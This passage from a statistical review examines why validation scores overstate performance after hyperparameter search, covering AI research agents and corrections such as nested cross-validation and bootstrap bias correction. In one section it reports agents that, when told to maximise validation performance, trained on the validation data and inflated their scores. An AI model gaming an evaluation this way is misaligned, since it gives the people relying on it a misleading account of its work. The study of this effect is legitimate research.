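They also let the test score guide the whole search. This raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolution, and 15 and 16.6 for two greedy agents. Using the test score only to choose the final script gave the full benefit with tree search and evolution, and more than 60% of it with the greedy agents. Most of the loss therefore came from choosing the final script by validation score, not from using validation scores to guide the search.

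The 9 to 13 points are a kind of test regret. As in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments, they probably overstate the harm, because when a script is chosen by its test score, part of that score is luck. Medals also have sharp cut-offs, so a very small difference in error can decide whether an attempt counts. The same caution applies to the roughly 10 points they gained by submitting the three scripts with the best validation scores and counting the best of them.

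### Fixed and hidden evaluation splits

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, suspected that the plateau in test performance came from how the agents evaluated their scripts, though it resembles overtuning from a long search. The agents had been drawing their own validation splits and reporting their own scores, so a script could rank first because of a lucky split or a programming error. In some cases, a bug in the evaluation code produced a perfect score on any split, and no correctly evaluated script could then score higher.

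The protocol randomly splits the labelled data once, into 80% for training, a 10% search split for scoring during the search, and a final 10% used only to choose the submission. The agent never sees the labels in either 10% split. A separate program runs each script and returns only its score on the search split.

They compared the two ways of scoring on 30 Kaggle competitions, with eight GPUs and several runs per competition. They measured percentile rank, the percentage of other entries on a competition's leaderboard that the submission would have beaten.

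| Hours of search | Self-reported scores | Fixed, hidden splits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.4 | 59.9 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 71.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 56.3 | 76.0 | 19.7 |

The standard errors are around four points, so the self-reported searches stopped improving after the first day but did not clearly get worse. (In the paper's text, the benefit is 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than its table implies.) The difference was already 16.5 points after three hours, but it should have started small if it came mainly from overfitting that builds up over a long search.

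Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared using the search split and the untouched split to choose the final submission, and found only a marginal difference. Test performance kept rising with either split. They concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier stagnation, and that the agents had not memorised the validation data.

The continued rise in test performance is good evidence for this. The comparison between the two splits is weaker evidence, because using an untouched split removes the effect of adaptation but not the effect of picking the best of many noisy scores. Even so, a script chosen with knowledge of the test scores would have ranked only about four points higher.

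The protocol fixed the split, hid the labels, took scoring away from the agent and set aside data for the final choice all at once, so it is harder to say which part helped. Only the last part was tested separately. Much of the benefit could come from catching faulty evaluation code.

Using the same split for every script should help even when there are no bugs, because separate splits make the scripts' chance errors less correlated, which widens the expected gap. A search that keeps the script with the luckiest split is overfitting to noise, even though it has not fitted particular examples, so "noise" and "overfitting" are not really rival explanations here.

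Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used the same protocol on 20 research tasks, scored so that 1 matches the best published result. At each step, their agent proposed several changes to a script. Picking one at random led to a final average of 0.684. Running them all and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748, while keeping the one with the best test score gave 0.759. Selecting by validation score therefore achieved about 85% of the improvement from selecting by test score. This loss was much smaller than the one Toledo and colleagues found, though the tasks, language model and measure also differed.

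### Counting descriptions instead of hyperparameters

When *J* is not fixed, a bound on the gap needs another measure of the search's size. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses the length of the shortest message that would let someone else rebuild the selected model.

Suppose there is a list of M possible messages, drawn up before anyone sees the validation data, and each message leads to one fixed model. For any single model whose loss lies between zero and one, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its validation error differs from its true error by more than ε to 2exp(−2n_Vε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the M models is at most M times as large. Setting that total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

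$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n_V}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list, including the one the search selects, has a validation error within ε of its true error. For a grid search, M is the number of settings and ln M is proportional to the number of hyperparameters, *J*, so counting hyperparameters is a special case. An agent that edits code has no grid, but we can still count the messages.

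One way to keep M small is to restrict the information the agent receives about the validation data. In the version Bertran and colleagues tested, the agent submits a model and receives a single bit indicating whether the model beat the best one so far. They adapted this from the "ladder", a mechanism that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for competition leaderboards. Once the training data and random seeds are fixed, the agent's next script depends only on the bits it has received, so each sequence of bits leads to one model.

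The first model always counts as an improvement. With at most T submissions, the improvements up to and including the *j*-th can therefore fall in at most

$$M_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

different patterns. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements, and divided a total error probability of 5% equally among the seven. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound works out as follows.

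| Improvement | Possible patterns | Largest difference from true error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 |
| Seventh | 14 million | 4.7 |

Fourteen million patterns are slightly more than the ten million settings in a grid of seven hyperparameters with ten values each. Yet the agent can change thirty hyperparameters between submissions without affecting the bound, because only the bits carry information about the validation split. The limits of 50 and seven must be set before the search starts, because choosing them afterwards to make the bound look good would invalidate it.

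A classifier's accuracy varies less by chance near 94% than near 50%. A sharper inequality that uses this fact reduced the final width on CIFAR-10 from 4.7 points to 2.5.

The same formula applies to a written prompt, but the bound is much looser. If a prompt can contain 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln M is about 380, and the bound with 5,000 validation examples is about 20 points. The bound is so loose because M includes every possible string of tokens, and hardly any of them are sensible instructions for training a model. A short prompt that works is therefore evidence that the strategy is simple, but it doesn't give a tight guarantee.

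### Short prompts and one-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on eight datasets. The tasks included predicting income from census records, classifying images, training a language model and generating images. Most validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the one for the language model had five million tokens.

In the first experiment, an "explorer" agent tried up to several hundred changes per task and saw only the score from the validation data. Its performance on a separate test set closely followed its validation performance on all eight datasets. A second agent then condensed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the "reproducer", received this prompt and the training data, but not the validation data or any of the explorer's code.

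They repeated this for each of the 41 models that had set a new best validation score. With prompts limited to 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, for 38 of the 41. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Doubling the limit to 64 tokens gave the same count. A reproducer with an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried information.

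In the language-model task, the description could be much shorter than the number of hyperparameters would suggest. The explorer's final model had about thirty settings that differed from the defaults, almost as many as Feng and Simon's 31 penalties. A 16-token prompt was enough to reproduce its performance, but an eight-token prompt, which omitted the batch size among other things, was not. A prompt can be this short because the reproducer can supply the usual training choices itself, so the prompt has to specify only the unusual ones.

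A 5% margin is wide, however. If the explorer reaches 94% accuracy, a reproducer with 89.5% still passes. The test can rule out a large validation-specific advantage, but not a gap of one or two points, which is what we would expect from most of the recorded hyperparameter searches.

In the second experiment, the explorer received only the single bit. Its test results on all eight datasets were as good as with full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, validation and test accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the guaranteed range. Exact scores apparently helped the explorer very little. Bertran and colleagues suggest that this is because it mostly chooses between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

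Compressible strategies may not be needed to explain such small gaps, because the large validation sets could account for most of the result. On 5,000 examples, the best of 1,000 independent scores from classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 94% would be only about 1.1 points too high. The experiments do show that these agents produce far smaller gaps than the worst case for an adaptive search, in which a few hundred submissions could produce a gap of 20 points or more.

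Neither experiment completely rules out the possibility that the language model saw a public validation set during its own training and could use it without receiving any information through the prompt or the bits. Bertran and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that the explorer improved gradually and that very short prompts failed. One of their datasets, a simulated gene-expression problem, is also some evidence against it, because they generated the data themselves and the 32-token prompts worked for all four of its models.

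### Agents that can read the validation examples

The gaps became large when Bertran and colleagues encouraged overfitting. They gave the agents the validation examples and labels, and told them their sole objective was to maximise validation performance. In five of the eight tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10, and in two of those they added wrong labels.

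At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the test result in relative terms. With a test accuracy of 80%, for example, this means a validation accuracy above 88%. The agents had trained on the validation data. Some fine-tuned a finished model on it, others mixed it into the training set, and on two tasks they switched to training on validation data alone.

The advantage disappeared when a reproducer tried to follow the strategy from a 128-token prompt. At all 38 checkpoints, its validation result was more than 5% worse than the explorer's. This happened at only six of the other 64 checkpoints, so a failure to reproduce was a fairly reliable sign of overfitting.

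Here the validation responses affected the weights directly, and a neural network has more than enough weights to fit a few hundred examples. This is a different problem from tuning too many hyperparameters. The experiment confirms that the restricted channel matters, but it cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of the instructions, because the two changed together on every task.

### Gap size across agents and validation sets

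Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the gap for a more conventional search with far more repetitions. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier of forest types. Each change altered at most two components, such as the model type, the variables used or the hyperparameters. The agent adopted the best candidate if it outscored the current classifier on a fixed evaluation set. The researchers repeated the search 30 times and measured true performance on 50,000 other examples.

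With 2,000 evaluation examples, the measured improvement over the starting classifier exceeded the true improvement of 7.04 percentage points by 0.43 points (standard error 0.11). With 10,000 examples, the excess was 0.15 points (standard error 0.06), smaller by a factor of about 2.9. For five times as much data, the expected reduction is a factor of 2.2 when choosing among distinct, equally good models, and a factor of five under the linear approximation for smooth tuning. The standard errors are too large to decide between the two.

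About 19% of the changes that the agent adopted with the smaller evaluation set brought no improvement on the other examples. Each time, the search replaced its leading model with one that was no better, as happens in overtuning. These changes did little harm overall. Sun and colleagues also ran a stricter version that adopted a change only on strong statistical evidence and told the agent only which change, if any, had been adopted. It adopted 3.2 changes per run instead of 13.0, none of them false, and ended with practically the same true improvement, 7.02 points. Its gap was 0.05 points, within the margin of error of zero. As in the one-bit experiment, the agent did not need to see the scores.

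*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, three times each, with 100 validation runs per search. All six used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, and none could see the test data. The average difference between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy. The average test improvement ranged from 0.13 to 0.19.

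These differences are absolute values, so a run whose test result was better than its validation result also counts towards the average. The optimism gap could therefore be considerably smaller than this average. But Zou and colleagues count any result below the baseline as zero improvement, which hides part of the gap in the worst runs.

The size of the difference did not correlate significantly with the final test improvement (0.10, p = 0.08). This fits the simulations with penalty parameters, where either the best or the worst model could have a large gap. The agent whose scripts varied in the fewest directions had the smallest difference, and the one whose scripts varied in the most had the largest. Spearmint's widely scattered trials also produced a large gap in Feng and Simon's experiments. But the other four agents do not follow the pattern closely, and six agents are too few to establish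 it.

These results mostly agree with the statistical evidence. Gaps are small when the validation set has thousands of examples and shrink as it grows, and false steps are common but usually do little harm. The one apparent conflict is over *J*. About thirty choices caused no visible gap in a language model, whereas 31 penalties caused a gap of 20 in a regression. The ratio J/n_V, which sets the gap in the linear approximation, was more than 100,000 times as large in the regression, because the regression had 30 validation observations and the language model had five million tokens.

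The agents' results therefore neither refute nor test Feng and Simon's first explanation, because in all these experiments the agent could eventually change almost anything. A direct test would use the same agent and data and vary only how many parts of the script the agent may change.

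## Methods that reduce or correct the over-optimism

An analyst may want tuning to pick a better model, or may want an honest estimate of the tuned model's error. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone was the first to clearly separate these two uses of cross-validation, as "cross-validatory choice" and "cross-validatory assessment". A method that helps with one may not help with the other. For example, correcting the validation error after the search doesn't change which model was chosen.

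### An untouched test set

The simplest way to avoid an over-optimistic estimate is to measure the selected model's error once on a test set. If the analyst then changes the model because of the result, the test set becomes another validation split.

A test set requires no extra model fits, but it leaves less data for training and tuning. With a true error rate of 20%, 1,000 test examples give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, while 100 give 4 points. This tradeoff is worst in small samples, where the bias is largest. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) reports from earlier experiments that with fewer than 100 observations, the best cross-validated ROC AUC is often 5 to 10 points too high. Holding out 20 of those observations as a test set removes the bias but can add noise larger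 than that bias, because a ROC AUC measured on 20 examples can have a standard error of about 13 points.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation treats tuning as part of training and cross-validates the two together, so every observation serves in a test set at some point. For example, with 100 observations, five folds and 20 candidate values of a penalty parameter λ, each round uses 80 observations to choose λ and fit the model, then tests that model on the other 20.

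1. Set aside one fold of 20 observations.
2. On the other 80, run four-fold cross-validation for all 20 values of λ. This takes 80 fits.
3. Refit the model with the best λ on all 80 observations, and measure its error on the 20 set aside.
4. Do the same for the other four folds and average the five errors. So far this makes 5 × 81 = 405 fits.
5. To get the final model, run ordinary five-fold cross-validation on all 100 observations and refit with the best λ, which takes another 101 fits.

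Tsamardinos and colleagues give the number of fits in nested cross-validation as K²C + K + 1, for K folds and C settings. With five folds and 20 settings, that is 506 fits, compared with 101 for ordinary cross-validation. Ten folds would need 2,011.

The five rounds may select five different values of λ, which is acceptable because the average estimates the error of the whole procedure, not of one particular λ. The method works with any search, including gradient descent over 31 penalties, since each round repeats the entire search without using the outer fold.

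Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested the method on at least 1,000 simulated datasets. Each dataset had two classes of 20 samples, with 6,000 random features in place of gene-expression measurements. The features had the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%.

They tuned two classifiers: shrunken centroids, which has one hyperparameter, and a support vector machine with two. Shrunken centroids pulls each class's average profile towards the overall mean, then assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average. The lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. For each classifier, this error was more than 20 points too low on over a fifth of the datasets. Evidently, tuning one or two hyperparameters is enough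 to make pure noise look predictable when there are only 40 samples.

Nested cross-validation gave an average error estimate of 54.2% for shrunken centroids. In another simulation, where ten of the features did differ between the classes, it gave an estimate of 35.3% for the support vector machine, whose true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon's outer loop left out one sample at a time, and they attribute both overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40.

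That cannot explain the 54.2%, because the true error is 50% at every sample size when there is no signal. A likelier cause is that leaving out one sample unbalances the classes. The remaining data always contain 19 samples from the left-out sample's class and 20 from the other, and an average of 20 random profiles lies slightly closer to a new sample than an average of 19. Without shrinkage, a nearest-centroid classifier would misclassify the left-out sample about 62% of the time. Tsamardinos and colleagues recommend folds large enough to preserve the class proportions, which avoids this problem.

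### A correction from the individual folds

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, proposed an estimate of the optimism gap that needs no new fits. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation already provides the error e_k(λ) of every setting in every fold k. Let λ̂ be the setting with the lowest average error and λ̂_k the one with the lowest error in fold k alone. The estimated gap is

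$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[e_k(\hat\lambda)-e_k(\hat\lambda_k)\big]$$

and the analyst adds it to the lowest cross-validation error. The reasoning is that the lowest error within a fold is too low for the same reason as the lowest error overall, while e_k(λ̂) is closer to a fair estimate.

Their example used the activity of 4,718 genes in 128 tissue samples, some healthy and some from brain and spinal cord tumours. They tuned shrunken centroids on half the samples by ten-fold cross-validation. The lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%, and adding the correction of 2.7 points gave 7.4%. The error on the other half was 8%. Over 100 random splits, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

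The correction was less reliable in simulations. The table shows results for 40 observations, 1,000 features and no signal, so the true error is again 50%. The last column is the correction divided by the gap it was meant to estimate.

| Classifier | Folds | Lowest cross-validation error | Corrected error | Correction ÷ true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 10 | 38.4% | 51.1% | 1.1 |
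| Support vector machine | 10 | 47.5% | 49.8% | 0.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10 | 43.0% | 57.7% | 2.1 |
| Boosted trees | 10 | 43.2% | 55.2% | 1.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 | 43.0% | 52.4% | 1.3 |
| Boosted trees | 5 | 42.5% | 51.1% | 1.1 |

Tibshirani and Tibshirani suspected that folds of only four observations caused the erratic results. A short calculation supports this. Suppose all settings are equally good and the lowest cross-validation error is on average *g* below the true error. Each of the K folds has 1/K of the observations, so its errors are √K times as noisy and its lowest error is about √K·*g* too low. The correction is the difference between these two gaps, (√K − 1)*g*, which is 2.2*g* with ten folds, 1.2*g* with five, and exactly *g*, the right amount, with four. The figures for nearest neighbours and boosted trees are close to this. Those for the other two classifiers are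 not, but the calculation relies on a normal approximation, which is crude for a fold of four observations because its error rate can only be a multiple of 25%.

When tuning is smooth and each fold has many more observations than there are hyperparameters, the linear approximation gives a correction of (K − 1)/2 times the true gap, or 4.5 times with ten folds. The method is therefore probably even less suited to a search over many penalties.

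Tsamardinos and colleagues point out another flaw. The errors in the folds cannot be negative, so the corrected error always lies between one and two times the cross-validation error. An error rate of 70% could become 140%, while one close to zero hardly changes. In Feng and Simon's example with 31 penalties, even doubling the validation error of 18.9 would give 37.8, still slightly below the test error of 38.9. (They used a single validation split, so there were no folds to compare.)

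The correction can also make the estimate less accurate when there is little over-optimism to correct. Tibshirani and Tibshirani tried it on five classifiers with 400 observations, 100 features and a real signal. It moved the estimate further from the test error for three of them and closer for only one.

### Resampling the predictions

Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid small folds by pooling the predictions from all of them. Their method, bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation, works as follows.

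1. Run ordinary cross-validation, and store each setting's prediction for each observation from the fit that left that observation out. This gives a table with a row for every observation and a column for every setting.
2. Draw rows at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original table. On average, about 63% of the original rows appear at least once.
3. Find the setting with the lowest error on the drawn rows.
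4. Measure that setting's error on the rows that were not drawn.
5. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000) and average the errors from step 4.

Each chosen setting is scored only on rows that were not used to choose it, so the selection does not bias the score. The estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic, probably because each choice uses only 63% of the distinct observations, which makes it a little worse than a choice made on all of them. The method reuses stored predictions, so the number of model fits stays at 101 in the example above.

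Tsamardinos and colleagues simulated tuning with 20 to 1,000 observations and 50 to 2,000 settings. The best setting's cross-validated accuracy was up to 17 percentage points too high, while nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap estimate of accuracy was on average 1.3 points lower than the nested estimate, and 3.4 points lower in the worst case, with 20 observations. On samples of 20 to 500 observations from nine real datasets, with 610 settings, both methods also had low bias, although it varied between datasets.

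The spread of the 1,000 errors also gives a confidence interval. The intervals were mostly too wide, which is safer than too narrow, but with 500 observations they often failed to contain the true performance on two of the nine datasets.

Because the correction takes so little computation, the analyst can use the time saved to improve model selection. Repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times with different folds takes about as many fits as nested cross-validation. With 40 or more observations, repeated cross-validation chose better models than nested cross-validation on all but two datasets, where the results varied with sample size. Repeated cross-validation also reduced overtuning and test regret in the recorded searches.

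But the bootstrap corrects only for the choice among the stored settings, not for adaptive overfitting during the search that produced them. After a gradient search over 31 penalties, the last few settings would fit all the validation responses well, including those in the rows that the bootstrap did not draw, so the correction would probably be far too small. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem because it repeats the search.

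### Tuning fewer hyperparameters

These corrections don't change which model the search selects. To change that, Cawley (2012), in *Over-Fitting in Model Selection and Its Avoidance*, suggests using the usual remedies for overfitting in training: fewer parameters, regularisation and early stopping. In the experiments with Bayesian optimisation, stopping the search early mostly saved computing time.

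In penalised regression, the obvious way to tune fewer hyperparameters is to use a single penalty for groups known to be alike. In the linear approximation with 200 validation observations, going from eight penalties to one lowers the error added by selection from 0.040σ² to 0.005σ², and the gap between validation error and true error from 0.08σ² to 0.01σ². Sharing a penalty therefore improves the model if the error with the best shared penalty is less than 0.035σ² above the error with the best separate ones. It also reduces the computation needed for the search.

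Feng and Simon's simulations fit this reasoning, since separate penalties brought the model closer to the truth only when the curves actually differed. In their sparse group lasso example, pooling the penalties made the gap between validation and test error much smaller but the model clearly worse.

### Penalising the hyperparameters

An analyst can discourage penalties from taking extreme values instead of forcing them to be equal. Cawley and Talbot (2007), in *Preventing Over-Fitting during Model Selection via Bayesian Regularisation of the Hyper-Parameters*, did this for kernel methods, whose leave-one-out error takes little computation. The search minimises the cross-validation error plus a penalty on the hyperparameters, which acts as a Bayesian prior about their likely values. According to Schneider and colleagues, the penalty applied to the squares of the hyperparameters that set how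 quickly similarity falls with distance, and it could improve performance on new data.

The linear approximation shows how much there is to gain. Along one direction, let *d* be the distance from the predictions that the penalty favours to the best ones. A complete search adds σ² to the total squared error on new responses. With the ideal penalty strength, the search covers only a fraction d²/(d² + σ²) of the distance to the minimum, and it adds

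$$\frac{d^2\sigma^2}{d^2+\sigma^2}$$

This halves the extra error from selection if *d* = σ, but reduces it by only a tenth if *d* = 3σ. The ideal strength never makes the model worse on average, but nobody knows *d* in advance. In the earlier example with eight directions and a ridge penalty of κ = 1/4, the error on new responses would be 1.53σ² for *d* = σ, slightly below the 1.54σ² of a complete search, but 1.69σ² for *d* = 3σ.

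Schneider and colleagues add that the method requires knowing how each hyperparameter affects model complexity, which is often unclear for modern learning algorithms. The effect is easy to determine for penalty parameters. One could, for example, penalise the distance of each log λ_j from their average. Strengthening this penalty would move the parameters from nearly separate to effectively pooled.

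### Choosing more cautiously among the settings

Another approach changes only how the analyst picks the final setting. The analyst can run the search on the validation data as usual, then choose among the leading settings by their error on a separate held-out selection set. The search never used this set, so a setting can't win merely because it suits the validation split.

Schneider and colleagues report that Lévesque (2018) tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets and compared several remedies. Using a separate selection set to choose the final model made the models worse, because it left less data for the rest of the process and this outweighed the benefit of a less biased choice. For AI agents with a fixed, hidden search split, an additional split for the final choice made only a marginal difference.

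Lévesque had more success choosing the setting with the lowest error predicted by the surrogate, the statistical model used in Bayesian optimisation, instead of the lowest measured error. This needs no extra data. Suppose one setting has a measured error of 18 while similar settings have errors around 22, and another has an error of 19.5 in a region where all the errors are close to 20. The second would probably have the lower predicted error. This smoothing helps only if the noise in neighbouring scores is independent. On a fixed validation split, models with similar settings tend to make the same mistakes, so the surrogate will also predict low error in a region where the measured errors are low by chance.

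In *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data* (1997), Andrew Ng argued that when the validation data are noisy and there are many candidate models, it can be better to choose one whose validation error is not the lowest.

The setting with the lowest score would still be the best choice if every score had the same amount of normal noise, but it can be a poor choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose there are 100 settings, half with a true error of 30 and a standard error of 1, and half with a true error of 33 and a standard error of 4. The lowest score averages about 27.7 in the first half and about 24 in the second, so the setting with the lowest score overall usually comes from the worse half. The setting with the 20th lowest score has a more than 80% chance of coming from the better half.

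Ng's algorithm, LOOCVCV, uses the data to set how far the chosen candidate should be from the lowest validation score. It estimates the true error of the best of *n* candidates for different values of *n*, finds the *n* with the lowest estimate, and converts it into a percentile of the validation scores. It then selects the candidate at that percentile. Schneider and colleagues report that LOOCVCV beat the usual rule on noisy artificial data but was too cautious when there was little noise. It also adds computation. Because it assumes that the candidates are independent draws, it suits random search but not gradient descent or Bayesian optimisation.

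### Reshuffling the splits

In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) drew a new random split for each hyperparameter setting, training on 80% of the data and validating on the other 20%. They then chose the setting with the lowest validation error and refitted it on all the data. Analysts usually score every setting on the same split to make the comparison fair. Reshuffling requires the same number of fits as using a fixed split.

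This should widen the optimism gap. Two random validation splits of this size share a fifth of their examples on average, so in Nagler and colleagues' large-sample approximation, the correlation between two settings' validation errors falls to a fifth of its original value. For the 100 equally good classifiers with 500 validation examples, a correlation of 0.9 would drop to 0.18, and the expected gap would grow from 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points.

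Reshuffling can still improve the selected model. On a fixed split, similar settings have similar random errors in their validation scores. If the split happens to favour a worse region, all the settings near the best one score badly, and the search has no chance of choosing any of them. Reshuffling gives each setting its own split, so at least one of the good ones will probably score well. The risk is that a single bad setting may also score well by chance.

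Which effect is stronger depends on the problem. Nagler and colleagues simulated a search over one hyperparameter whose true error followed a parabola, with 10,000 runs for each combination of conditions. Reshuffling helped when the parabola was flat, so that many settings were nearly as good as the best, and when the noise was not too strongly correlated between settings. When the noise was strongly correlated, a fixed split shifted the whole curve up or down without moving its minimum much, and reshuffling only made the minimum harder to find.

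The searches in the reshuffling collection come from their main experiment. With ROC AUC as the measure, reshuffled holdout selected models about as good as those from five-fold cross-validation, with about a fifth as many model fits. Reshuffling had only a small effect on cross-validation. The theory predicts almost none, because every observation is used for validation exactly once however the folds are drawn. With log loss, reshuffling rarely helped, and in small samples it usually made the model worse.

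The two Bayesian optimisers tested, HEBO and SMAC3, also chose better models with reshuffled holdout, and their lead over random search shrank.

In 2025, Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning and the gap in the same random searches. The table gives the effect of reshuffling.

| Searches included | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, where present | Test regret | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
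| All conditions | +4% | +5% | – | – |
| Holdout with ROC AUC | −23% | −24% | −0.6 points | +5.5 points |

Across all conditions, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning. With holdout and ROC AUC, it reduced overtuning and led to better models. But the validation score overstated their performance by 5.5 points more than without reshuffling, so an analyst who judged the method by this gap would have rejected it.

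In theory, reshuffling is less promising for searches over dozens of penalties. Neighbouring penalty settings probably make very similar errors, and reshuffling did harm in the simulation when errors were very similar. Gradient descent would also have to follow a validation error that changes at every step.

Anyone who reshuffles the data splits needs a separate estimate of the final model's error. The bootstrap correction can't be applied directly, because it requires every setting's predictions for the same observations. An untouched test set or an outer cross-validation loop around the whole search still works.
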